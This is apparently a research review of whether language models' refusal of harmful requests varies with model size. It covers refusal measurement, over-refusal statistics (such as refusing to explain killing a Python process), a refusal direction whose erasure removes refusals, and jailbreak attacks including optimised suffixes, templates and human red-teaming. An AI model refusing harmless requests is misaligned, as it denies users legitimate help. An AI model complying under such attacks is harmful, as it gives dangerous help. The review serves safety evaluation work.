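# Does refusal depend on model scale the way capabilities do?

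## What would it mean for refusal to depend on model size?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Small models have under a billion parameters, and large ones have hundreds of billions. In this report, "scale" without a qualifier means the number of parameters.

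Chat models are trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each next token in a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Later training turns it into an assistant, and the part that teaches it to decline harmful requests is called safety training. Developers may give the model examples of good refusals to imitate, or collect judgments about which of two replies is better and reward the preferred kind.

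Larger models tend to be more capable because much of their ability comes from predicting text better. Refusal, by contrast, is a behavior that developers deliberately add, and they choose how often it should occur. Whether it still depends on model size is an empirical question.

### How ability grows with size

The regularity on the capability side goes by the name of scaling laws. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss, a number for how badly a model predicts the next token. Given enough data, loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

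$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where $N_c$ is a fitted constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, whatever size one starts from, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.84. Training data and computing power obey laws of the same shape with exponents of their own. The form now in widest use, which *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) sets out, puts parameters and data $D$ together:

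$$L(N,D) = e + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $e$ is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset get, and the other constants come from fitting. A small model trained on a lot of data can therefore match the loss of a larger one trained on little.

Lower loss does not always bring a predictable gain in ability, though. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the rest, performance was noisy, stayed flat, jumped suddenly or got worse. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found a more regular pattern among the top scores. Using thousands of models, they estimated the 98th percentile of scores for a given amount of pretraining compute. It rises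 with the logarithm of compute along an S-shaped curve and then levels off. On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted to older models held up well for newer ones.

So "the way capabilities do" is a looser standard than the loss curves suggest. A refusal rate that rises and falls from one model size to the next would still resemble many capabilities. Refusal would differ from them if, across many model families and tests, size predicted it poorly while the training recipe predicted it well.

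### Counting refusals

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a text message that will trick a neighbour into handing over her bank password. If the chatbot replies that it won't help with fraud and instead offers advice on spotting such messages, it has refused. The refusal rate is the share of prompts in a set that the chatbot refuses.

Over-refusal is when a chatbot refuses a harmless request, such as when someone asks how to kill the weeds in a driveway and it replies that it cannot assist with killing. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes a test for over-refusal with questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a running program. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* gives the example of a request to translate a sentence about bomb-making into Spanish.

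Now the first user returns, says the message is for a character in a novel, and receives a complete, usable scam text. An evaluator would count this as a successful attack. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack or intervention.

The refusal rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%, because many replies neither refuse nor give harmful help. A chatbot might answer the password request with a paragraph on why banks use passwords. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of direct harmful requests and gave a successful harmful answer to 2.7%, so about half of its replies did neither. Some developers now aim for replies between refusal and harmful help. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a shift to "safe-completions", training that rewards safe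 and helpful replies instead of sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse. Under such training, refusal rates can fall without any loss of safety.

Researchers usually use software to label replies because there are thousands of them. The simplest method is phrase matching. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This catches stock refusals with little computation, but it also counts an apology followed by the full harmful answer as a refusal, so they had a separate model rate each reply for harmful content. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes two alternatives: a classifier trained specifically on refusals, which may miss patterns specific to a particular application, and a general-purpose language model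 instructed to judge each reply.

The choice of method for detecting refusals matters more in some studies than in others. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared methods against human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. Phrase matching was right 77.5% of the time and missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly indirectly worded ones. GPT-4o was right 94% of the time, and a smaller model built to judge refusals was right 90% of the time. The gap was narrower in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), where phrase matching agreed with human labels on 90.0% of replies and the WildGuard classifier on 96.3%.

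Judges also mistake real answers for refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of questions about culture, had human annotators review 500 replies that a small judge model had labelled as refusals. The annotators found a real answer in 27.2% of them.

A comparison across model sizes would still be valid if such errors affected all models equally, but they may not. If larger models refuse in more varied or indirect language, phrase matching would undercount their refusals and create a false downward trend in refusal rates.

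Even with perfect detection, safety figures depend on what counts as unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, collected replies from 13 open models and scored them all with the methods of five benchmarks. On one set of prompts, the share of "unsafe" replies was about 12% under one method and 97% under another. The first method counted a reply as unsafe only if it gave specific harmful details, while the second counted nearly any answer as unsafe. Refusal or safety figures for a small and a large model are comparable only if the same prompts and the same scorer produced both.

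### Inside the model

Refusal can also be studied inside the model. As a model processes text, it keeps a list of numbers, typically thousands, for each token. Each layer reads this list and adds to its values, and the running total is called the residual stream. The list defines an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of the numbers, much as north-east is a fixed mixture of north and east, and researchers can measure how far the arrow extends along it. Some directions correspond to recognisable properties of the text, such as its language or sentiment. Arditi and colleagues found a direction tied to refusal in each of 13 chat models. Erasing it reduced refusal, and adding it caused refusals of harmless requests.

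### Three separate claims

"Refusal does not depend on scale" could mean at least three things.

- **The rate claim:** larger models do not refuse harmful requests more often than smaller ones.
- **The cost claim:** safety training takes no more effort, and no less, to install in a larger model.
- **The mechanism claim:** whatever produces refusal inside the model is the same at every size.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. If a developer's largest model is harder to safety-train, the developer can spend more on training it, and the published refusal rates will look flat across model sizes even though the cost rose. Two models can also refuse the same 95 prompts out of 100 through different internal mechanisms.

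A steady rise in refusal rates with model size, across several model families and sets of prompts, would refute the rate claim. One family and one prompt set are not enough, as *Willing but Unable* (2026) illustrates with a family of code-writing models. On longer applications, refusals rose from 0% at 3 billion parameters to 73% at 7 billion and 100% at 14 billion. On short snippets, the same models refused 7%, 5% and 100%. Testing only the two smaller models would have shown a steep rise on the applications and almost no change on the snippets.

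Testing the rate claim also requires harmless prompts, because a model can raise its refusal rate on harmful prompts by refusing everything. *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses biology research prompts, ranks models by Youden's J, roughly the refusal rate on prompts that warrant refusal minus the rate on prompts that don't. Kimi K2.6 refused more than any other model in the panel but had a J near zero. If refusals do rise with size, larger models may be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones (sensitivity), or they may have a lower threshold for refusing.

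For the cost claim, Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, supplies a usable definition. Fix a safety target, for instance that the model answers at most 5% of harmful requests without over-refusing past some limit. The burden $B(N)$ is the amount of safety data or compute that brings a model of size $N$ to that target, and the working hypothesis is another power law:

$$B(N) = a N^{\alpha}$$

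Taken literally, the cost claim means that $\alpha = 0$. Canale instead sets the practical threshold at $\alpha = 1$, reasoning that the training budget grows with the model. As models get larger, safety takes a smaller share of that budget if $\alpha$ is below 1 and a larger share if it is above 1.

Whether larger models need more or less training to refuse reliably can depend on whether that training is measured in compute or examples. Canale reanalysed data on small text classifiers that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks. As model size $N$ increased, the compute needed to reach the target grew as $N^{0.60}$, while the number of training examples needed fell as $N^{-0.42}$. A model ten times larger therefore took about four times the compute and fewer than half the examples. These were classifiers, not chat models, and the training recipe varied with size, so the figures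 are better evidence that the unit matters than of how refusal scales. A direct test would give the same safety data to untuned models of many sizes and record how much each one needs. Canale found no earlier paper that had measured the training needed in this way.

Testing the mechanism claim requires changing one thing inside the model and seeing whether refusal changes, because even precise refusal rates can't settle it. Directional ablation does this by removing the component of the model's activations along one direction. If removing a single direction eliminated refusal in small models but left most of it intact in large ones, that would be evidence against the claim. Similar effects at every size would support it, but only to a limited extent. The residual stream usually has more dimensions in a larger model, so directions from models of different sizes can't be compared directly,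 and "the same mechanism" has to mean that they play the same role, judged by their effects.

### Why compare within a family, and why that falls short

Models from different developers differ in nearly everything, including data, architecture, safety policy, and the effort spent enforcing that policy. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found no effect of parameter count on refusals of politically sensitive prompts. Llama 8B was the most likely to refuse outright, while Mixtral 8x7B, a considerably larger model, had the lowest refusal rate. The paper plausibly attributes these results to the developers' safety methods, but larger differences between developers could hide a real effect of size in a comparison like this.

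Models of the same size can differ greatly in how often they refuse. In *RSI Arena* (2026), AI agents each further trained the same base model, with no instruction about safety. Three of the resulting models refused 54%, 63% and 64% of harmful requests, compared with 99% for NVIDIA's own version. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of safety behaviour, also found that refusal behaviour varied less within model families than across them, although the difference in over-refusal was not statistically significant (p = 0.07) with so few generations per family.

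Pooling model families can also hide a relationship that exists within each one. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and found practically no correlation between how often a model carried out harmful instructions and how often it over-refused (−0.10). Among the seven Claude models the correlation was −0.89, and among the seven Gemini models it was −0.82. These are small samples, and the models differ by generation as well as size, but pooling could easily hide a size trend in the same way.

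Comparing sizes within one model family removes many of the other differences between models, but it doesn't guarantee that only size varies. Canale asks for at least five sizes spanning a factor of a hundred, with the same data and recipe throughout. Pythia, a research family running from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, meets the data requirement because every model was trained on the same text in the same order. Qwen2.5 comes in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but architecture and pretraining settings vary across them.

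In its successor, Qwen3, training differs even more between model sizes. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers trained the dense models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters by distillation, meaning that these models learned to reproduce the outputs of larger teacher models, here the 32-billion and 235-billion models. A flat refusal rate across the small Qwen3 models might therefore reflect their shared teachers more than a lack of dependence on size, and a jump in refusals between 14 and 32 billion parameters might come from the change in training method.

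Developers may also give small models less safety training, because they expect less harm from them or have less budget for them. *Willing but Unable* offers this as one possible reason why its 3-billion-parameter model rarely refused, and adds that results from a single model family cannot confirm it. If refusal increases with model size within a family, the larger models may respond better to safety training, or they may have received more of it.

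### When every model passes

Even a well-matched family of models reveals nothing about how refusal depends on size if the test is too easy. The *o1 system card* reports that on OpenAI's standard refusal test, GPT-4o and the small o1-mini each scored 0.99 for avoiding unsafe output, o1-preview scored 0.995, and o1 scored the maximum of 1. Because of this ceiling effect, the models may differ in ways the test can't measure.

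Suppose a small model refuses 98 of 100 harmful prompts and a large one refuses all 100. If both had a true refusal rate of 99%, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about a quarter of the time. A much longer test would reduce the uncertainty, but a trend between 98% and 100% would still be little evidence of how model size affects refusal of harder requests.

By August 2025, OpenAI described its standard test as "relatively saturated" and no longer a useful signal of small changes, and introduced a harder one drawn from realistic conversations. Harder tests make differences visible again, but switching to them interrupts the long series of scores needed to show a trend. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones because policies, graders and datasets change over time.

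The problem affects small models too. The chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and without any intervention they refused nearly all of 100 plainly harmful requests. The rate claim predicts this result, but a test this easy would give the same result even if the claim were false. The similar refusal rates are therefore weak evidence for the claim until harder prompts or attacks lower them enough for differences between models to show.

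## Do larger models refuse harmful requests more often?

In some model families, larger models refuse harmful requests more often, at least up to a few billion parameters. Above that size, many models refuse nearly every plain harmful request, so any trend would be hard to see. Studies that pool models from many developers find almost no relationship between refusal and size. These findings concern plain requests, which make no attempt to get around a model's safeguards.

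### Pooling many developers

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* tested 21 open models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters and a few with 32 to 72 billion. Llama 3.3 70B classified each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. Across the models, the over-refusal rate was almost uncorrelated with the share of toxic prompts that drew an unsafe answer (r = −0.032, p = 0.89).

The near-zero correlation is consistent with the models differing both in how readily they refuse and in how well they tell toxic prompts from harmless ones. If they differed only in how readily they refuse, the correlation would be strongly negative, because models that refused more harmless prompts would also accept fewer toxic ones. If they differed only in how well they tell the two apart, it would be positive, because the better models would make fewer errors of both kinds.

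Models of similar size refuse at different rates. OR-Bench consists mostly of prompts that sound risky but are harmless, along with some toxic ones. Among models of about 7 billion parameters, refusals of harmless prompts ranged from 0.04% for Mistral to 40.7% for Airavata, an Indian model. Airavata still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the toxic prompts. Qwen2.5 7B refused only 0.8% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to only 0.16% of the toxic ones.

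The audit's conclusion is that refusal behaviour is stable within families "across generations and scales", and that later training therefore matters more than size. The evidence for stability across scales is thinner than the evidence for stability across generations. The paper's statistical test compares successive generations of Llama and Qwen, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Even there, Llama's over-refusal on one benchmark went from 6.6% to 17.1% and back to 8.6%. For size itself, the audit offers three comparisons, shown here on OR-Bench:

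| Model | Over-refusal | Unsafe answers to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.32% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 0.13% | 15.69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26% | 4.36% |

The Qwen2.5 models all score too close to zero to show whether size matters. The larger DeepSeek model gave about half as many unsafe answers as the smaller one without refusing more harmless prompts, which suggests it is better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The larger Llama model refused fewer harmless prompts and answered more toxic ones, so it seems less willing to refuse in general. But the two Llama models come from different releases, and Llama 3.3 70B was grading its own replies. The unsafe-answer rates are also less reliable than the over-refusal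 rates. When a second judge, Qwen2.5 32B, relabelled the replies, the two judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their unsafe-answer rates correlated at only 0.356.

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* tested the same two Llama models and found the same result. The study gave seven models 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets that X had removed or withheld, and half were variations on prompts that are sensitive in China, rewritten for other countries. Llama 3.1 8B refused 63.1% of the prompts and Llama 3.3 70B refused 32.5%. The refusal rates for the other five models were 20.5% for Mixtral 8x7B, 21.0% for OLMo 7B, 25.8% for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, 37.4% for GPT-4o, and 38.7% for Qwen2.5 32B.

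Across the six models with known sizes, the rank correlation between size and refusal is about −0.1, consistent with the study's conclusion that parameter count has no effect. But with only six models, a rank correlation would have to reach almost 0.9 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Many of the prompts are also contentious without being harmful, so refusing them less often is not obviously worse.

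In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two smallest models, complied fully or partly with 8% of the prompts, the lowest share. Qwen3 32B in its reasoning mode had the highest, at 38%.

The largest of these pooled comparisons covers only harmless questions. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur et al., 2026) used questions from public-opinion surveys in the Middle East and North Africa. Some were bland, such as how important family is, and others touched on topics that safety training often targets, such as domestic violence or religious tolerance. The paper defines the "safety tax" as the refusal rate on the sensitive questions minus the rate on the bland ones. Among 17 safety-trained models with published sizes, the rank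 correlation between safety tax and parameter count was 0.169 (p = 0.517).

The paper concludes that the training recipe predicts the tax and scale does not. The claim about scale is a little strong for a sample of 17 models. By a standard approximation, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of size. The result is also about over-refusal, because none of the questions is a harmful request. A model family could refuse more harmful requests with each increase in size and still show a flat tax.

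OLMo-3 32B's refusal rate on the sensitive questions rose from 9.3% to 18.6% to 35.7% over three successive stages of training, with no change in size. Size also seemed to matter in this family, since the tax after the final stage was 9.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 25.3 points for the 32-billion-parameter one. Gemma 3 showed no such pattern. Its refusal rate on the sensitive questions dipped to 0.7% at 12 billion parameters and rose to 5.2% at 27 billion.

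### A steep rise in Qwen2.5

The clearest upward trend is among models small enough to often answer harmful requests. Before attacking each model in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) checked which requests from StrongREJECT, a published set of harmful requests, it refused. GPT-4o judged whether the model had answered. The smallest Qwen2.5 chat model, with 0.5 billion parameters, refused 55.6% of the requests, and the 14-billion-parameter model refused 98.1%. Of the sizes they tested, only the 3, 7 and 14 billion models refused more than 90%.

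A gain of 42 percentage points over that range is hard to compare with other results, because percentages bunch up near 100%. Moving from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures, while moving from 50% to 51% hardly changes it. Log-odds remove most of this problem. For a refusal rate $p$,

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rate of 0.556 corresponds to odds of about 1.25 to 1 in favour of refusal, and log-odds of 0.22. A rate of 0.981 corresponds to odds of about 52 to 1, and log-odds of 3.94. The larger model has 28 times as many parameters, which is $\log_{10} 28 \approx 1.45$ tenfold steps. The slope is therefore

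$$\frac{3.94 - 0.22}{1.45} \approx 2.6$$

per tenfold increase in size. Put differently, a model with ten times the parameters has about 13 times the odds of refusing. A family that refused half of all harmful requests at one size would refuse about 93% at ten times that size.

A line through two points always fits them, so its fit has to be checked at the sizes in between. The line predicts 81% at 1.5 billion parameters, 90% at 3 billion and 96% at 7 billion, which is consistent with Howe and colleagues' account of which models exceeded 90%. Extended to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which they did not test, it predicts 99.7%. Telling that apart from 98.1% would take several hundred prompts per model. So even if the slope stayed the same, a typical test of 100 or 200 requests would not reliably distinguish the larger models.

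The slope describes these particular models, and they differ in more than size.

- **Pretraining data.** Howe and colleagues estimate that the 0.5-billion-parameter model saw about 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones about 10.5 trillion. They extrapolated both figures from the previous Qwen generation. If they are right, the smallest model refused least despite having seen the most text.
- **Safety training.** Qwen2.5's later training had several stages, and the details are not public. The developer may have given the smallest model fewer safety examples, or chosen its examples differently.
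- **Readiness to refuse.** StrongREJECT contains only harmful requests, so the rise could partly reflect indiscriminate refusal. The audit's figures make this unlikely for the Qwen2.5 models from 7 billion parameters up, which refused under 1% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. Without a matching figure for the smallest model, though, one can't say how much of the rise is better discrimination.

The most serious problem, as with the code-writing models in *Willing but Unable*, is that we don't know how much safety training each model received. The larger models may have received more, and that alone could produce the slope of 2.6.

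### Fifty-nine small models

In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 chat models from 15 families, ranging from 135 million to about 5 billion parameters, along with two larger models as a baseline. They asked each model the same 70 harmful questions, five from each of 14 categories, and used a classifier to label whether each reply was harmful. Twenty-two of the 59 models gave harmful answers to more than half of the questions when asked directly.

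The two larger models did much better. StableLM-2 12B answered 18.6% of the questions harmfully, compared with 75.7% for the 1.6-billion-parameter chat model from the same series, about four times as many. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models in a family absorb safety constraints more effectively. Elsewhere in their results the pattern is much less regular:

| Series | Sizes (parameters) | Questions answered harmfully |
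|---|---|---|
| StableLM-2 Chat | 1.6B, 12B | 75.7%, 18.6% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 14B | 35.7%, 24.3%, 22.9%, 20.0% |
| PhoneLM | 0.5B, 1.5B | 55.7%, 34.3% |
| H2O-Danube3 | 0.5B, 4B | 62.9%, 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 3B | 12.9%, 14.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B, 3B | 21.4%, 27.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 270M, 1B | 12.9%, 22.9% |
| SmolLM | 135M, 360M, 1.7B | 48.6%, 68.6%, 71.4% |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.5B, 1.8B, 4B | 11.4%, 52.9%, 11.4% |

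The test has 70 questions, so each is worth 1.4 points, and a gap of less than roughly 12 to 17 points between two models could easily be chance. The gaps within Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and probably H2O-Danube3 are therefore too small to be evidence either way. StableLM-2 and PhoneLM clearly improve with size, while SmolLM clearly gets worse. In Qwen1.5, the middle-sized model differs from the others by 41 points, and the number of parameters is not a plausible cause.

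StableLM-2's log-odds slope, measured here for replies that were not harmful, is about 3.0 per tenfold increase in size. That is close to the 2.6 for Qwen2.5 in Howe and colleagues' test, but the agreement is partly luck. Stability AI released a second 1.6-billion-parameter version, StableLM-2 Zephyr, with different later training. It answered 61.4% of the questions harmfully, and starting from that version the slope is 2.2. Qwen3's slope is only about 0.6, and most of its improvement comes between the two smallest models. From 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the number of harmful answers falls from 17 to 14. The Qwen3 models' shared teachers may explain why the slope is so small.

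The survey also includes two versions of MiniCPM-2B that are the same size but were trained differently. One was trained only on example replies. The other then went through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The first answered 18.6% of the questions harmfully and the second 45.7%. This 27-point increase from one extra stage of training is larger than most of the differences between models of different sizes in the table. Wang and colleagues suggest that the preference data rewarded helpfulness and contained too few refusals.

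### When a small model tries and fails

The two studies got different results for Qwen2.5 0.5B, which answered 44% of the harmful requests in Howe and colleagues' test but only 12.9% in Wang and colleagues'. The studies used different questions, which could explain some of the gap, and the scoring probably matters too. Howe and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether the model had answered the request, while Wang and colleagues used a classifier to detect harmful content in the reply. A very small model may agree to help but produce something too vague or muddled to be harmful, which the first method could count as an answer and the second as safe.

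Neither study tests this explanation, which would require scoring the same replies both ways, but the quality of the text is at least consistent with it. Wang and colleagues found that the weaker model families repeated themselves heavily even in replies that the classifier labeled harmful. For example, when asked how to hurt someone, TinyLlama kept restating one generic phrase.

In larger models too, a lower refusal rate does not always mean more harmful answers. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, GPT-6-Luna's explicit refusals fell from 46.0% to 8.7% when it ran inside DrugAgent, an agent system for chemistry, but its share of harmful answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.3%.

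If small models often comply but fail to give useful help, rates of harmful answers make them look more cautious than they are. These rates could therefore hide a real rise in refusal with size, as they may for Qwen2.5 in the survey. They could also explain SmolLM's apparent decline, since the 1.7-billion-parameter model may comply no more often than the 135-million-parameter one and only be better at giving a usable answer. Refusal rates avoid this problem but have the opposite one, because they count compliance as a lapse even when the answer is too poor to cause harm.

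### Does the wording change?

Some models word their refusals differently at different sizes, which matters for any study that detects refusals by their phrasing. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each refusal for features such as an apology, criticism of the request, or an offer of something else, and then compared two pairs of models.

Llama 3.1 8B and 70B refused in nearly the same way. The frequency of each feature differed between them by 2.4 percentage points on average. That is no more than noise, since the same features differed by about 3 points on average when Li and colleagues collected a second round of replies to identical prompts from 13 of their models. Both Llama models mostly refused without giving a reason (77% of refusals for 8B and 68% for 70B).

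The average difference between Qwen3 8B and 32B was 8.7 points. The most striking difference was in apologies, which appeared in 14% of the smaller model's refusals and 61% of the larger one's. Phrase matching that relied heavily on "I'm sorry" would miss more of the smaller model's refusals and make refusal rates falsely appear to rise with model size. Real phrase lists include other expressions, so the actual error would be smaller.

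Li and colleagues conclude that model size has inconsistent effects on how refusals are worded. Release date seems to have a larger effect, at least for two developers. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and those from early 2026 in 0 to 4%. Comparing model sizes across different releases can therefore mislead about both wording and refusal rates. For example, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that Pixtral Large refused slightly less often than Pixtral 12B, but Pixtral Large is newer as well as bigger.

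### Safety scores and general ability

If larger models do refuse more, the reason might be general ability, which correlates only partly with size. The idea that safety scores could actually be measuring ability goes back at least to *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). The title is their term for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

Their method has three steps. They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on a range of ability tests, covering mathematics, medical questions and common sense among others, and put every test on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the single weighted mix of tests along which the models differ most. A model's position on that mix is its capabilities score:

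$$\text{Capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

where $B$ is the table of scaled scores and $PC_1$ holds the weights. For the chat models this one number captured 70.8% of the variation across all the tests. Finally, they computed the rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark. They did the same with training compute in place of the capabilities score.

Model size and ability are also only loosely connected across developers. Falcon 40B had a capabilities score of 0.54, while Mistral 7B, with less than a fifth of the parameters, scored 0.72. So even if a study pools models from different developers and finds no effect of size, ability may still have an effect.

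*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the work on the Alignment Forum, reports that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which developers often used as measures of alignment, correlated with the capabilities score at 0.79 and 0.62, while ability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Both benchmarks give higher scores to replies that people or a judge model prefer, and people tend to prefer replies from more capable models. Refusing harmful requests is a different kind of behaviour, and a very capable model may refuse none of them, so these two correlations do not apply to refusal.

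A later and more direct result comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared their small models' answers to plain harmful questions with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The rank correlation was −0.71, so the more knowledgeable models tended to give fewer harmful answers. The amount of training text had a weaker correlation with harmful answers, −0.49. If more able models were equally willing to answer, they should have given more harmful answers, since their attempts would succeed more often.

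The correlation of −0.71 across the 59 models could reflect large differences in their developers' resources, even if ability has no influence on refusal. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, whose small models did well on both measures, could afford more pretraining and more safety training than the small projects behind TinyLlama or MobiLlama. Testing whether ability itself affects refusal would require models that differ in ability but have had identical safety training.

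## Do larger models keep refusing under attack?

A model that refuses nearly all harmful requests when asked plainly may still answer many of them when they are disguised. Robustness is how well refusal holds up against such attempts, known as jailbreaks, and researchers usually measure it by the attack success rate. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional* (Pal, 2026), Qwen2.5 7B answered 8.8% of 400 harmful requests when asked plainly and 51.2% when the same requests were placed inside published jailbreak templates.

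In some safety-trained model families, larger models are harder to attack. Other families show no trend with size, and at least one kind of attack works better on larger models.

### Human attackers

The first large study of the question used people. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers hold conversations with a chatbot and try to make it behave badly, a practice called red-teaming. The workers made 38,961 attempts on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Each size came in four versions:

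- a plain language model;
- the same model prompted with examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation;
- a version that drafted 16 replies and kept the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful, which is called rejection sampling;
- a version trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to earn high ratings from such a scoring model.

The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, but size made little difference for the other three versions. The rejection sampling models were the hardest to attack overall, apparently because their replies were evasive, though the RLHF model matched them at 52 billion parameters.

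The RLHF trend appears in the scoring model's rating of the worst reply in each conversation, but the attackers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size. The attackers' ratings are noisy. When other reviewers judged a sample of the transcripts, agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

The scoring model is more consistent, but RLHF had trained the chatbots to raise that kind of score. Ganguli and colleagues also matched the scoring model's size to the chatbot's, so the largest chatbot learned from the largest scoring model. Better supervision could therefore explain part of the trend.

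### No trend from 7 to 70 billion parameters

Two years later, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) made a much broader comparison in *HarmBench* and found otherwise. They tested 33 models with 18 attack methods, ranging from human-written jailbreaks to automated search. Within six model families, at sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, they found no correlation between size and robustness. Robustness differed greatly between families, and they concluded that training data and procedures matter far more than size.

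Mazeika and colleagues tested optimised suffixes, which are strings of text that a search algorithm finds and adds to a request to make a refusal less likely. These attacks succeeded 31.8% of the time against Llama 2 7B and 30.2% against Llama 2 13B, so the larger model was barely more resistant. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model against a constantly updated supply of such attacks, and the success rate against it was 5.9%. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike the one used in training, such as those in which another language model rewrites the request.

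*HarmBench* counts an attack as successful if the model did what the request asked or "clearly tried" to. An attack that elicits malicious code therefore succeeds even if the code has errors. This rule separates a model's willingness from its competence, so a small model that tries to comply and fails is not counted as having resisted the attack.

The benchmark scores requests to reproduce copyrighted text differently from all its other requests, using a classifier that checks whether the text itself appears in the reply. The largest models had higher attack success rates on these requests. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the smaller models couldn't reproduce the text.

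The study could miss a modest trend with size because its 24 open models are split among six families, leaving only a few sizes in each. It also leaves out models below 7 billion parameters, where plain refusal rates rise most clearly with size in some families.

### With and without safety training

Howe and colleagues could test much smaller models because they attacked text classifiers, which sort text into categories such as spam and not spam. Even a tiny model can classify text well, and it is easy to tell when an attack has made it fail. Their classifiers, built from the Pythia family, ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and had no safety training.

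Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. On film reviews, optimised suffixes fooled the smallest classifier almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, though, a 6.7-billion-parameter model was easier to fool than one with 124 million parameters. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference.

The results were more regular for Qwen2.5's chat models, which do have safety training. The suffixes worked less often on each larger model, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

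Howe and colleagues scored each chat model only on requests it had refused before the attack, which separates robustness from the plain refusal rate. Without an attack, the smallest and largest models refused 55.6% and 98.1% of requests. If an attack overcame half of each model's refusals, they would answer about 72% and 51% of all requests, but the attack success rate would be 50% for both. The trend in attack success is therefore in addition to the rise in plain refusals. It may even be an underestimate, since the smallest model probably refuses only the most blatant requests.

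Howe and colleagues suspect that safety training makes size useful because larger models learn more from each example. They tested this with adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against itself. In each round, they added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool, then trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

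The pattern matched the one in the classifier data that Canale reanalysed. Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds but more computation, and they kept any initial lead but did not extend it. The experiment supports the proposed explanation for Qwen2.5 only indirectly, because it used classifiers rather than chat models.

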